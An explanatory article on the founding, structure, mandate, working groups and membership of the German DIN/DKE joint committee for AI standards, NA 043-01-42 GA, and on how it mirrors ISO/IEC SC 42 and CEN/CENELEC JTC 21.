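# The DIN/DKE Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence (NA 043-01-42 GA): Founding and Structure

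## What is a national mirror committee, and where does this one sit?

NA 043-01-42 GA is the German committee for artificial intelligence standards. Its members agree on the German position on draft AI standards from international and European committees and choose the people who argue for it abroad. DIN, the German standards institute, founded the committee in January 2018 and turned it into a joint committee with DKE, the German electrotechnical standards body, in 2021, according to slides by DIN (2023).

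A standard is a technical document on which interested parties have reached consensus, such as a vocabulary, a test method, or a set of requirements for a product or process. International standards are voluntary, though some countries write them into law and they are effectively required in some markets. Countries hold the seats in the bodies that write these standards, so German companies, universities, ministries and others with views on a draft use a mirror committee to agree on a common position. The mirror committee follows each project of an international or European committee and represents the country there.

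### DIN, DKE and the levels above them

DIN (Deutsches Institut für Normung) is a private non-profit association based in Berlin. According to DIN, about 600 employees organise the work of its 68 standards committees, and more than 40,000 outside experts supply the technical content. The committees cover fields such as construction, mechanical engineering and information technology.

DIN's claim to represent Germany rests on a contract it signed with the federal government on 5 June 1975. Standards work in Germany had begun in 1917, but until the contract no formal provision settled which body was the national standards organisation, according to *50th anniversary of the contract between DIN and the German government* (2025) by KAN, which represents occupational safety and health in German standards work. In the contract, the government recognised DIN as the responsible standards body for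 Germany and as the country's representative in non-governmental international standards organisations such as ISO. DIN cannot make law, because the contract gave it no sovereign powers, a point the German parliament's research service stresses in *Vertrag zwischen der Bundesrepublik Deutschland und dem Deutschen Institut für Normung* (2020).

In return, DIN must consider the public interest, keep its procedures fair enough for weaker economic players to take part, and give priority to standards projects for which the government claims a public interest. The government may set a deadline for such a project in consultation with DIN, but as far as the parliamentary researchers could tell in October 2020, it had never done so. The government's everyday influence comes from the seats that federal ministries hold on DIN's governing board, the advisory boards of standards committees and some working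 committees.

DKE is a joint organ of DIN and VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, under a contract of 13 October 1970, as a handbook chapter from VDE Verlag explains. Within DIN it is standards committee NA 022, but VDE runs its daily operations and employs its staff, as Gabler (2019) points out in *KI-Normung und -Standardisierung auf nationaler, europäischer und internationaler Ebene*. DIN calls such a body an external standards committee. DIN's *DKE German Commission for Electrical, Electronic & Information Technologies* lists DKE as the German member of the electrotechnical organisations IEC and CENELEC.

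The split between general and electrotechnical standards runs through all three levels:

| Level | General standards | Electrotechnical standards | Committee for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | DIN | DKE | NA 043-01-42 GA |
| European | CEN | CENELEC | CEN/CENELEC JTC 21 |
| International | ISO | IEC | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 |

Information technology does not belong clearly to either ISO or IEC, so they handle it in a joint technical committee, JTC 1, whose subcommittee 42 is responsible for AI. CEN and CENELEC also have a joint committee for AI, JTC 21. Its remit includes standards that underpin EU legislation, and it also considers whether Europe should adopt SC 42's standards. NA 043-01-42 GA is the German mirror committee for both SC 42 and JTC 21, as DIN's pages on *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 Artificial intelligence* and *CEN/CLC/JTC 21 Artificial Intelligence* show.

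Under the internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026), each country sends one common delegation to a joint European committee, and the country's members in CEN and CENELEC appoint the representatives together. DIN and DKE therefore have to agree on a single German position on AI.

### From a draft to a German vote

A mirror committee is an ordinary DIN working committee that represents German views in European or international standards work. Sehnert (2018) described the procedure in *Artificial Intelligence at DIN e.V*, a few months after the AI committee was founded. First, a DIN standards committee decides, usually through its advisory board, to take part in a European or international project. It then makes one working committee responsible for the subject. That working committee collects German views and presents them to the European or international committee by submitting written comments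 and sending representatives.

When a draft arrives, the members discuss it and merge their objections and proposals into one German comment. When the draft later comes up for a vote, they decide whether Germany accepts or rejects it. The rules for standards committees that DIN (2025) put into force in July 2025 list both tasks, along with choosing the delegation for meetings abroad. Members who never travel can still influence the outcome, because the comment goes out in the committee's name.

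Most of this has to happen before the international meeting. The 2026 ISO/IEC directives make national bodies responsible for forming a technical standpoint early, taking account of all the domestic interests concerned. They discourage substantial new comments at the meeting because the other delegations would have no chance to consult their own countries.

Under DIN's rules, a committee has consensus when nobody maintains a substantiated objection after discussion, even if the members are not unanimous. If opposition persists, members may in justified exceptions vote on the content of a standard, and a simple majority decides, not counting abstentions. According to KAN, the contract's public-interest clause also led to a rule that, without consensus, a committee may not decide against the unanimous vote of any one stakeholder group. Occupational safety is such a group at DIN, so its representatives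 can, if united, block a decision that industry members favour.

If the members still cannot agree, Germany's remaining options include abstaining in the European or international ballot. ISO and IEC encourage countries to abstain when they lack a national consensus. A German abstention on an AI standard may therefore reflect strong disagreement among committee members rather than indifference.

#### Delegates and experts

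The committee sends people abroad in two roles. Delegates attend the meetings of a committee or subcommittee, such as SC 42, where countries take decisions. They present the mirror committee's agreed position and report back afterwards. The mirror committee could in theory send a different delegation each time, though Sehnert advises some continuity.

Experts write the text in the working groups underneath. In Gabler's example from the AI committee, a German delegate goes to SC 42, while a German expert joins its joint working group on the governance implications of AI. The expert takes part as an individual and does not officially represent Germany. This gives experts, in Sehnert's words, "considerably more negotiating room in technical questions". They need it because drafting a definition or a test method involves trying out wordings and giving up some of their own, which they could hardly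 do if every change needed approval from Berlin.

This freedom is limited because the finished draft goes back to the countries for a vote, and the mirror committee can reject a text that its own expert helped to write. Sehnert acknowledges this risk and advises the committee to pick experts who can identify with the national position and to involve them in preparing it. The experts are still independent inside the working group, but the committee has already exercised influence by choosing them.

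German experts must usually work actively in the mirror committee to get a place in the corresponding European or international body, according to DIN's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of the standards committee to which the AI committee belongs. The exceptions are experts named by a European or international organisation with liaison status, who mainly represent that organisation. Sehnert recommends inviting them to the mirror committee as guests, so that they at least know the German view and the committee knows what they are working on.

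#### One country, one vote

Each full member of ISO has one vote, whatever the size of its economy, so Germany's vote in SC 42 counts as much as Luxembourg's. DIN holds the German membership there.

In Europe, each member of CEN or CENELEC also casts a single vote, and many decisions need only a simple majority. To approve a European standard, though, CEN and CENELEC normally apply a second test, which favours populous countries such as Germany. In CEN, at least 55 per cent of the votes cast must be in favour, and the countries voting yes must have at least 65 per cent of the population of all countries that voted. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes plus 71 per cent of the weighted votes.

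Standards requested by the European Commission, including those supporting the EU's AI Act, follow another procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, the organisations count these ballots twice, once for all members and once for a class of members called "Blue-type". A yes vote from the Blue-type members is enough to approve a European standard. If the full membership votes yes but the Blue-type members vote no, the technical committee and then the technical boards look for a compromise. If they don't find one, the Blue-type members decide. "One country, one vote" is therefore only roughly true of JTC 21, though it is accurate for SC 42.

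### The committee's place inside NIA

Within DIN, the AI committee belongs to the Standards Committee Information Technology and Applications, or NIA after its German name. NIA gives international standards the highest priority. It supports European projects where somebody can show a specific European need, and it writes purely national standards mainly to prepare international proposals. Mirroring is therefore the normal business of its working committees. The AI committee's number gives its place:

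| Part of the number | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NA | *Normenausschuss*, standards committee |
| 043 | NIA, the standards committee for information technology |
| 01 | Subject division 01, basic standards of information technology |
| 42 | Artificial intelligence |
| GA | *Gemeinschaftsarbeitsausschuss*, joint working committee |

The 42 matches SC 42, and the same pattern appears across NIA. Committee 043-01-07 mirrors SC 7 (software and systems engineering), 043-01-22 mirrors SC 22 (programming languages) and 043-04-27 mirrors SC 27 (IT security). In DIN's table for December 2025, nine of the twelve entries in subject division 01 share a number with a subcommittee they mirror. The pattern has exceptions. Committee 043-01-29 mirrors SC 2 as well as SC 29, and subject division 02 numbers its committees in sequence. Another exception, NA 043-01-08 AA, "Resource-efficient Software and Artificial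 Intelligence", also has AI in its title but is a separate committee. It first met in June 2025 and mirrored no European or international body that year.

The letters at the end give the type of body. AA stands for *Arbeitsausschuss*, an ordinary working committee. AK stands for *Arbeitskreis*, a working group below a committee, whose number has an extra pair of digits. For example, NA 043-01-42-02 AK is a group under the AI committee. A DIN project page lists it as the German body responsible for the European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The AI committee itself was an AA until it became a joint committee (GA), so Gabler's slides from 2019 have "NA 043-01-42 AA". The *Jahresbericht 2025* uses GA for the committee in its table of committees but still uses AA in its staff list.

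GA means that two standards committees share a working committee under a written agreement. DIN's model text for such agreements assigns the lead and the administration to one of them. The other may authorise a set number of voting experts, who represent its interests and report back to it. NIA does not lead every joint committee that has a NIA number. Its joint committee on ergonomics, 043-01-35 GA, also has a number from the ergonomics standards committee, which is in charge of it. For the AI committee, the annual report gives only the NIA number and names NIA employees as administrators of the committee and all its working groups, which suggests that NIA leads it.

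NIA's four subject divisions, including the "01" in the AI committee's number, only sort topics and have no management role. The working committees sit directly below NIA's joint steering committee (*Gemeinschaftslenkungsausschuss*). About 20 of its members come from the IT industry, trade associations, public administration, research and DIN's consumer council. The chairs of the working committees, including the AI committee's, bring the total to about 35. The steering committee is called "joint" because DKE and the mechanical engineering standards committee also have representatives on it. This gives DKE a route into NIA's steering that does not depend on the AI committee.

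The steering committee sets NIA's strategy and distributes money and staff among its fields of work, based on regular reviews of each working committee's activities. It also chooses the German delegations to JTC 1, the parent of SC 42, and sets broad limits on how they act. A smaller executive board, with a seat for the federal economics ministry, handles urgent and operational decisions between meetings.

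The AI committee decides the technical position on an AI draft, but its resources depend on NIA, the level above it. NIA is funded by DIN's income from selling standards, project funds from industry and the state, and fees from many of the people who sit on its committees. In 2025 this was not enough to cover its international and European commitments, and the steering committee considered giving up the secretariat of JTC 13, the European committee for cybersecurity. NIA took the problem to the German government's strategy forum for standardisation and then obtained further funds. NIA runs neither the SC 42 nor the JTC 21 secretariat, so it has no comparable role to lose in AI, though its staff helped JTC 21's working groups with individual projects that year.

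## How was the committee founded, and when did it become a joint one?

DIN founded the committee alone in 2018, and DKE became a partner in it almost four years later, in November 2021. The committee can appear to have been joint from the start because it kept its number and DIN's web pages now list it under its joint name.

### JTC 1 creates SC 42

The committee was founded in response to an international decision. At its 2017 plenary, JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of ISO and IEC, created SC 42 by passing Resolution 12. DIN reprinted the resolution on 1 December in *Save-The-Date am 23. Januar 2018 "Künstliche Intelligenz"* (2017), without giving the plenary's date or location.

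Resolution 12 defines SC 42's scope as "Standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence". It also tasks SC 42 with leading and promoting JTC 1's programme of AI standards and with giving guidance to other committees in JTC 1, ISO and IEC that develop AI applications. JTC 1 left SC 42 to decide its internal structure at its first meeting, but recommended foundational standards, computational methods and trustworthiness as topics.

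The guidance task made SC 42 responsible for AI in general, regardless of which product uses it. Germany had no committee with that remit, so DIN announced in the same notice that NIA would set up a mirror committee.

### The founding meeting

DIN had already held a workshop on 23 October 2017, before the founding meeting. The meeting's agenda includes a look back at the workshop but doesn't list its subject or participants. The subject was presumably AI standards.

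In its notice of 1 December, DIN asked people to keep 23 January 2018 free for the founding meeting at its Berlin offices. The agenda, DIN's *Tagesordnung zur Gründungssitzung des NA 043-01-42 AA „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2017), is dated 6 December. DIN planned for the meeting to run from 10:30 to about 16:30, starting with an introduction to how standards work proceeds and who pays for it. DIN evidently expected newcomers, since experienced committee members would hardly have needed this introduction. It was probably right, as Sehnert said that summer that most of the committee's experts were "new" and that the committee was working from scratch.

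After the review of the workshop and some information about SC 42's scope, the participants were to found the committee in six steps:

1. Decide whether to found it.
2. Check that all interested parties were represented.
3. Elect a chair and one or more deputies.
4. Define the committee's field of work.
5. Hear about the first concrete projects.
6. Settle the committee's structure.

"Interested parties" are the groups with a stake in a subject, such as industry, research, public authorities and consumers. A committee made up only of software companies would fit badly with DIN's duty to include weaker economic players. Because the participants checked second whether these groups were represented, they could notice a missing one before they elected a chair or fixed the scope.

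The agenda was only a plan, and DIN had put the committee's number in the title seven weeks before anyone could vote on founding it. But Sehnert, who worked on AI standards at DIN, confirmed in July 2018 that the committee had existed since January. The committee's deputy chair, Höhndorf (2023), also gives "January 2018" as the founding date in *KI-Standardisierung auf nationaler und internationaler Ebene*. Neither mentions the day, so the date of 23 January comes only from the notice and the agenda.

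DIN's monthly journal, DIN-Mitteilungen (2022), gave a conflicting date in January 2022, putting the founding of the working committee in 2017. That can hardly be right, because the decision to found it was still on the agenda in December 2017. The 2017 date may refer to the workshop or the announcement instead. January 2018 is the better date because Sehnert gave it within months of the founding.

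### SC 42 meets in Beijing

SC 42 first met in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018, when the German mirror committee was about three months old. JTC 1 had formally created SC 42 before DIN founded the mirror committee.

The timing mattered because the Beijing meeting decided what SC 42 would do. According to Sehnert, the delegates passed 14 resolutions. Among other things, SC 42 took over the work on big data and added societal concerns to its programme. By July it had four groups, led by different countries:

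| Group | Led by |
|---|---|
| Foundational standards | Canada |
| Computational approaches and characteristics | China |
| Trustworthiness | Ireland |
| Use cases and applications | Japan |

The first three match the topics JTC 1 had recommended, and the fourth was an addition. Germany led none of the groups, but it supplied the editor for the project on AI concepts and terminology, which became ISO/IEC 22989 in 2022. Having a mirror committee early may have helped Germany get that role, though Sehnert does not make that connection.

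### DKE joins in November 2021

The committee belonged to DIN alone for its first years. DIN called it a DIN working committee in an undated diagram about the first German Standardization Roadmap for AI, a plan that identifies where AI standards are needed.

While DIN had a general AI committee, DKE worked on AI product by product in several of its own committees. One of its working groups, DKE/AK 801.0.8, wrote VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a guide to developing trustworthy AI systems that builds on the functional safety standard IEC 61508. In its review of the year, *That was electrotechnical standardization 2021* (2021), DKE presented this guide as the first AI standard.

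The same review, dated 8 December 2021, lists the new joint committee under November, the most precise date on record. Höhndorf gives only the year, and DIN-Mitteilungen reported the change in its January issue without a date. Because DKE sorted its highlights by month, November could be when the two organisations announced the change rather than when they agreed on it.

DIN-Mitteilungen makes clear that DIN and DKE had cooperated on the AI roadmap since 2019 and that the joint committee came afterwards. DKE's English text is misleading because, right after the sentence about the committee, it says that "since 2019, this has served" to coordinate the roadmap, which implies that the committee has existed since then.

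Neither organisation explained who took the decision, but NIA and DKE probably settled it between themselves, since a joint committee rests on a written agreement between two standards committees. DIN's governing board, the *Präsidium*, apparently did not take it. None of the board's 22 resolutions for 2021, printed in the same issue of DIN-Mitteilungen, concerns the AI committee. The board approved a new field of work for DIN's entire standards committee on colour, so it seems to decide on changes at that level and leave individual working committees to others.

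DIN and DKE described the founding of a new body, but Höhndorf wrote that the existing committee was converted (*Überführung*). His description fits better because the committee kept its place in NIA and its number, except for the final letters.

#### The stated reasons

DIN-Mitteilungen gives three reasons for the change. DIN and DKE wanted to pool German expertise on AI, which they regarded as a cross-industry topic. They wanted to give German companies, researchers, public bodies and consumers better access to European and international projects. They also expected more standards work at European level and hoped to handle it better together.

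The article links the third reason to EU law. In spring 2021 the European Commission had proposed the regulation that became the AI Act, in which standards were to play a central role. DIN expected the joint committee to have an important part in writing them.

#### What changed and what stayed

The joint form gives DKE a formal share in the German position through its own voting experts. An engineer who had dealt with AI only in DKE's product committees could now reach SC 42 and JTC 21 through a body that DKE co-owns, which is probably what DIN meant by better access.

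The committee's basic tasks as a mirror committee stayed the same. DIN-Mitteilungen does not mention closing any of DKE's product-related groups, so the joint committee may not have replaced them.

NIA also kept the administration. Höhndorf's organisation chart from May 2023 shows the joint committee in the same place within NIA as the old working committee. A recent example is an international standard for teams of humans and machines, on which work began in June 2026. DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, assigns it to one of the joint committee's working groups and lists a contact person at DIN in Berlin.

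### The cybersecurity committee as a precedent

DIN and DKE had founded a joint committee for cybersecurity six months earlier, in May 2021. DKE's explanation in its review of the year closely resembles the later one for AI. DKE wrote that cybersecurity increasingly cut across fields and that it expected more European standards work, including on harmonised standards, which companies can use to show that they comply with EU law. The new committee took charge of German work in two European bodies, CEN/CENELEC JTC 13 and the cybersecurity committee of the telecommunications standards organisation ETSI.

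Upcoming EU legislation was a motive here too. The Commission had announced a proposal on the cybersecurity of connectable products for the second half of 2021, according to DKE's *EU-wide cybersecurity regulation*, and DIN and DKE had published a joint position on it with BDI, the federation of German industry. *DIN and DKE "Cybersecurity" joint committee founded*, in the trade publication Computer & Automation, describes the aim as giving German stakeholders better access to help shape upcoming EU rules.

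DIN's page for JTC 13 lists the cybersecurity committee under an NIA number, NA 043-04-13 GA. DIN's *Cyber Security (CYBER)*, the entry for a firewall standard that DKE began in July 2026, also lists the committee under a DKE number, DKE/K 151, with a contact at DKE's Offenbach office. The AI committee has no DKE number in DIN's listings, so DKE seems to run part of the joint work in cybersecurity but not in AI.

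### Did JTC 21 prompt the change?

The creation of JTC 21 is an obvious explanation for the 2021 conversion. CEN and CENELEC share that committee, and DIN belongs to CEN and DKE to CENELEC, so it would seem to need a shared German counterpart.

DIN and DKE may have made their committee a joint one because CEN and CENELEC share JTC 21. The dates fit this explanation. CEN and CENELEC announced JTC 21 on 3 March 2021 (*CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). When the Commission presented its AI proposal on 21 April, they pointed to JTC 21 as their means of supporting the deployment of AI in Europe (*European standards support EU ambitions on artificial intelligence*, 2021). The German joint committee followed in November, and DIN-Mitteilungen mentioned JTC 21 as one of the two bodies it would mirror. But neither DIN nor DKE said this was why they converted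 the committee, so the explanation is an inference.

There are good reasons to doubt that simple account. ISO and IEC share SC 42, yet DIN had mirrored it for almost four years without a joint committee. DIN's slides from May 2019, *KI-Normung national und europäisch*, show that its working committee was also already mirroring the CEN/CENELEC focus group on AI, a forerunner of JTC 21 that DKE and DIN led together with AFNOR, the French standards body. DKE's leading role in that group did not require a joint committee in Germany.

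A further case, cybersecurity, suggests that a joint European committee was not enough to prompt a joint German one. According to Fumy, the chair of JTC 13, CEN and CENELEC created that committee in 2017, and it first met on 7 November of that year. DIN and DKE did not form their joint committee until about three and a half years later, when EU legislation on cybersecurity was approaching.

The legislation explains the timing of both cases better. Once the Commission planned to rely on European standards for its AI rules, the German position on those standards became more important to manufacturers in DKE's fields, whose products might have to comply. JTC 21 still matters in this account because the expected work would take place there.

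CEN and CENELEC based their decision to create JTC 21 partly on the German AI roadmap, which DIN and DKE had coordinated. In the month the joint committee was formed, DIN, DKE and three federal ministries gave the go-ahead for a second edition of the roadmap. Converting the committee into a joint one may thus have formalised a two-year-old partnership just as it was about to get much more European work.

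## What is the committee's mandate, and how does it divide the work?

The committee develops standards and practices for AI tools, processes and fields of application, taking into account the opportunities and risks for society. Sehnert described the scope this way in July 2018, and DIN's annual report for 2025 uses almost the same words. The scope doesn't exclude any industry or type of AI.

In practice, the members mostly work on drafts from abroad. Sehnert noted in 2018 that the committee "essentially" reflects the work of SC 42. DIN's annual report for 2023 lists seven documents published that year in the committee's field, none of them purely German. Five were ISO/IEC standards and two were European adoptions of ISO/IEC reports.

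### What the committee mirrors

In 2018, the committee mirrored only SC 42. By 2019, it also followed the CEN/CENELEC focus group. JTC 21 had replaced the focus group in Höhndorf's list of the committee's tasks by May 2023.

This gave the members a different kind of European work, because the focus group published a roadmap for AI standards in Europe, whereas JTC 21 writes the standards. According to DIN, JTC 21 also covers AI-related data use and advises other technical committees that deal with AI. In May 2023 its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, was German, but the leaders of its four working groups came from France, Luxembourg and the UK.

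The committee's workload grew quickly. Sehnert's chart from 2018 shows two AI projects at SC 42, Gabler's from June 2019 shows 15, and Höhndorf's slides from May 2023 list 29. Höhndorf also listed 17 projects at JTC 21. Four of these were European adoptions of texts that SC 42 was still writing, so the German committee had 42 different documents to follow.

### Proposing new standards

Gabler and Höhndorf both also gave the committee the task of proposing new standards at national, European or international level. Mirroring starts from an existing draft, but to propose a standard, members have to find a gap and persuade others that it needs filling.

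The committee has written a document of its own, DIN/TS 92004, a German technical specification on AI risks. A DIN technical specification needs less consensus than a full standard. The committee's first working group, AK 01 for AI quality and testing, started on 16 March 2022 to write this specification, which appeared in July 2024, according to DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024).

The specification helps an organisation identify and analyse the risks of a particular AI system that uses machine learning. According to DIN's summary, it covers three objectives throughout the system's life cycle: reliability, avoidance of unwanted bias, and autonomy and control. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants could use it to look for sources of bias, from the collection of training data to daily use. The final title refers to "risk identification and analysis" instead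 of the working title's "risk scheme". This is more precise because the results feed into an organisation's wider risk management.

DIN published the text in English, which makes it easier to use as the basis for an international proposal. Such a proposal would fit NIA's policy of writing national documents mainly for this purpose, but DIN's entry doesn't mention one.

Other German AI documents with similar numbers came from outside the committee. DIN SPEC 92001, on quality requirements and life-cycle processes for AI, came from a DIN workshop. Sehnert explained that such a workshop can publish within a few months and that the document lists its authors.

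AK 01 is now dormant (*ruhend*), according to DIN's *KI-Qualität und Prüfverfahren*. NIA gives this status to working committees that temporarily have no projects, and AK 01 probably became dormant because it had finished DIN/TS 92004, its only recorded project. In 2023, NIA also made a working group on secure devices for the Internet of Things dormant and noted that it could reactivate the group if needed. The same presumably applies to AK 01.

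### The German AI roadmap

The committee also gets ideas for new standards from the German Standardization Roadmap for AI. The economics ministry commissioned the second edition as part of the federal government's AI strategy, according to CEN-CENELEC's *DIN and DKE published the second edition of the German Standardization Roadmap*. More than 570 specialists worked on it. According to DIN's *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024), they identified 122 needs, of which 85 concern standards, 18 research and 9 legislation.

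Committees then have to write the missing standards or get them written abroad. DIN's diagram from the time of the first edition labels the links between the roadmap, the AI committee and the international bodies "exchange" and "identification of needs". Presumably the committee could provide information for the roadmap about what SC 42 was already working on, and the roadmap could list what was missing.

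By May 2023, the committee had an ad hoc group for the roadmap's recommendations. Höhndorf's chart shows a second ad hoc group for a "criticality matrix and taxonomy", presumably a way to classify AI systems by how much harm they could do. DIN's annual report for 2023 confirms that the committee was working on needs identified in the roadmap and planned to start European or international projects on them.

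One of these needs is a programme for assessing and certifying AI across industries, which is the roadmap's first overarching recommendation. In April 2024, DIN named the joint committee and the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 as two contributions to it. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems. SC 42 was already writing this standard, so the committee could pursue the German recommendation by mirroring that international work.

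It is hard to tell how much new work the roadmap has generated. DIN listed DIN/TS 92004 as a new project for the second edition, but had already listed AK 01, the group that wrote that document, as a new body for the first edition.

DIN also uses the roadmap to recruit AI specialists into standards work. By 22 April 2024, it had recruited 247 people, including 63 who joined committees. A later version of the DIN brochure that reports these figures raises them to 316 and 72. The figures cover all of DIN's work on the roadmap, so only some of these people will have joined the AI committee.

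### Four working groups since 2024

Sehnert reported in 2018 that the experts worked in groups, each on a specific AI topic. But the committee had little formal structure for years. Höhndorf's 2023 chart shows only AK 01 and the two ad hoc groups under it, and none of these had the task of mirroring SC 42 or JTC 21.

Four more working groups followed in 2024:

- **AK 02:** foundational standards and conformity
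- **AK 03:** data
- **AK 04:** trustworthiness
- **AK 05:** applications

According to DIN, the committee divided its work because it had a large number of projects and its experts had different interests. It had more than 100 members by then. Someone who had joined to work on data quality, for example, would have had little reason to attend a discussion of certification rules.

The working groups now mirror and discuss all projects. The joint committee kept only two jobs, preparing for the plenary meetings of SC 42 and JTC 21 and giving members a place to discuss general standards policy. This division matches how often the international and European bodies meet. According to Höhndorf, their plenaries take place two or three times a year, while their working groups can meet as often as once a month.

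DIN doesn't specify whether a working group decides the German vote on a draft or only prepares it for the joint committee. The short list of jobs left to the joint committee suggests that the working groups decide.

In 2025, the five bodies met 43 times:

| Body | Meetings in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Joint committee | 8 |
| AK 02, foundational standards and conformity | 11 |
| AK 03, data | 8 |
| AK 04, trustworthiness | 9 |
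| AK 05, applications | 7 |

The joint committee met seven times online and once in Berlin, with the option to join remotely. It had met more often before the split. The annual report for 2023 gives 16 meetings but lists only 12 dates, and AK 01 met another three times. The new structure therefore at least doubled the total number of meetings, but members who follow only one subject can skip most of them.

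### Which German body mirrors which SC 42 group?

The new working groups largely copy the structure of SC 42. The annual report for 2025 assigns SC 42's groups as follows, where "JWG" means a joint working group that SC 42 shares with another committee.

| SC 42 group | Subject | German mirror |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | AK 02 |
| WG 2 | Data | AK 03 |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | AK 04 |
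| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | AK 05 |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | AK 05 |
| JWG 2 | Testing of AI-based systems | AK 04 |
| JWG 3 | AI in health informatics | NA 176-02-05 AA, AI in medicine |
| JWG 4 | Functional safety and AI | DKE/AK 914.0.11, functional safety |
| JWG 5 | Natural language processing | NA 105-00-06-01 GAK, language processing |
| JWG 6 | Conformity assessment schemes | AK 02 |
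| Joint advisory group | AI and sustainability | AK 05 |
| AHG 4 | Liaison with SC 27 (IT security) | AK 05 |
| AG 3, AHG 7 | Roadmapping, review of joint development | Joint committee |

The joint committee mirrors SC 42's WG 1 to WG 5, although the same report states that it mirrors all of SC 42's working groups. Other German committees mirror the joint groups on health, functional safety and language processing.

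The exceptions make sense because these groups need specialists from another field. JWG 4, for instance, works with an IEC committee on functional safety, which means keeping equipment safe when something fails. DKE already had a group for that subject, which still mirrors JWG 4 even though DKE has shared the AI committee with DIN since 2021. The committee for AI in medicine is newer, and DIN lists it among the bodies founded during the implementation of the roadmap's second edition. A German hospital or device maker that wants to influence an AI standard may therefore need to join a committee other than the joint AI committee.

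SC 42 has added groups that are not in the table. One is JWG 7, which it shares with ISO's committee for financial services. AK 05 mirrors JWG 7 (DIN's *Joint Working Group ISO/IEC JTC1/SC 42*). JWG 7's projects include a report on which AI standards the financial industry needs, which began on 21 October 2025 (DIN's *Standardization needs for the application of artificial intelligence in the financial services*). The joint committee itself mirrors another new group, AHG 8, which deals with good practice for new proposals (DIN's *Best practices for new proposals*).

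DIN's web pages don't always match the annual report. The *Foundational standards* page lists the joint committee as the mirror of WG 1, while the report lists AK 02. The web page may predate the working groups or give only the parent committee. The report is the better guide to who does the work, since DIN's project pages also assign WG 1's projects to AK 02.

### European projects are assigned one by one

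JTC 21 divides its work differently from SC 42. Its working groups cover strategy, operational aspects, engineering aspects, foundational and societal aspects, and, since the 2023 list, cybersecurity. Because the German groups follow SC 42's structure, they have no fixed counterparts in JTC 21, so DIN assigns each European project to a German group individually.

DIN's *Information technology* (2025) shows, for example, that AK 02 is responsible in Germany for ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, and that JTC 21's group for operational aspects is responsible for it in Europe. SC 42's trustworthiness group, whose obvious German counterpart is AK 04, wrote the standard. A member interested in trustworthy AI could therefore miss it by following only AK 04.

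The cybersecurity group is a partial exception, because DIN's *Joint standardization on Cybersecurity for AI systems* names the joint committee as the group's German mirror. Individual projects can still go to a working group, since the annual report describes this as the general method for JTC 21.

### An example: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation must assess AI risks, examine how its systems affect people and society, and carry out internal audits. SC 42's WG 1 wrote the standard, which dates from 2023.

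DIN can adopt an international standard directly, with a number that begins with "DIN ISO/IEC", or CEN and CENELEC can first make it a European standard, which DIN then publishes as "DIN EN ISO/IEC". The European route has wider effects because all CEN and CENELEC members must adopt a European standard and withdraw conflicting national ones.

Both were under way for ISO/IEC 42001 in autumn 2025:

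| Date | Route | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2025 | European | Adoption project begins as prEN ISO/IEC 42001 |
| 19 September 2025 | National | DIN issues the draft E DIN ISO/IEC 42001 in German and English |
| November 2025 | European | Date of the European draft |
| 19 November 2025 | European | DIN begins a project for the German version, DIN EN ISO/IEC 42001 |

DIN's national draft reproduces the international standard in both languages. The public usually has four months to object to a German draft standard before it becomes final. AK 02 mirrors WG 1, so it was probably responsible for this draft as well.

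On the European route, DIN lists JTC 21's group for operational aspects as the responsible European body and AK 02 as the German one. DIN's *Information technology* lists the same two bodies as responsible for the project that began on 19 November. If the European adoption succeeds, the resulting German version would replace any direct national adoption. DIN hasn't explained why it pursued both routes, but a national edition could have given German companies an official text in their own language sooner.

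The European adoption was already planned in May 2023, when Höhndorf listed it among JTC 21's current projects and the international text was still a draft. The project that began in September 2025 therefore appears to be a restart.

AK 02 also handles a related project, guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001. Work on this guidance, the future ISO/IEC 42003, began on 11 March 2025, according to DIN's project page *Information technology*.

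### The AI Act standards are late

After the European Commission formally requested AI standards, the committee made European work a priority for 2024. In the annual report for 2025, NIA's managing director wrote that JTC 21 still had considerable difficulty reaching consensus on the AI Act standards and would miss the Commission's deadline.

Of the four Commission requests NIA was working on that year, the AI request was the only one for which it announced a missed deadline. Standards for the digital product passport, an electronic record of information about a product, were due in 2026 despite controversial discussions. Drafts for data spaces and the first drafts of cybersecurity standards had appeared.

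In September 2026, Europe still did not have the complete set of standards for the AI Act. On 11 September, DIN issued the German and English draft of EN 18228 on AI risk management (DIN, *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). Risk management is one of the central subjects because the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a risk management system. The draft still had to go through public comment and approval, which makes a final standard before 2027 unlikely. Other AI Act standards may be further along.

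## Who sits on the committee, and who has chaired it?

The committee had 27 experts in June 2018, five months after its founding, and 111 by the end of 2023. They come from business, research, public authorities and other interested parties, but DIN's figures don't show how many belong to each group. Tarek Besold chaired the committee in 2023, and Peter Deussen had succeeded him by the end of 2025.

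### From 27 experts to 111

In July 2018, Sehnert described the committee as "open for more" experts. The committee had 36 active experts by mid-2019, according to Gabler, and more than 100 by November 2022, according to Höhndorf. DIN's *Jahresbericht 2023*, NIA's annual report, gives 111 for the joint committee and 23 for its working group on AI quality and testing, AK 01. Some people probably sat on both, so adding the two numbers would overstate the total.

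NIA's working committees should not normally have more than 21 members. The AI committee exceeded this limit within half a year and had more than five times that many members by 2023. The committee for multimedia standards, which mirrors the groups behind JPEG and MPEG, was also over the limit that year, with 132 members. Most neighbouring committees were much smaller. Software engineering had 17 members, cloud computing had 7 and data management had 4.

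Most of the growth came between mid-2019 and late 2022. None of these sources explains why, but it probably helped that in those years DIN and DKE recruited specialists through the AI roadmap, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and DKE became a partner in the committee.

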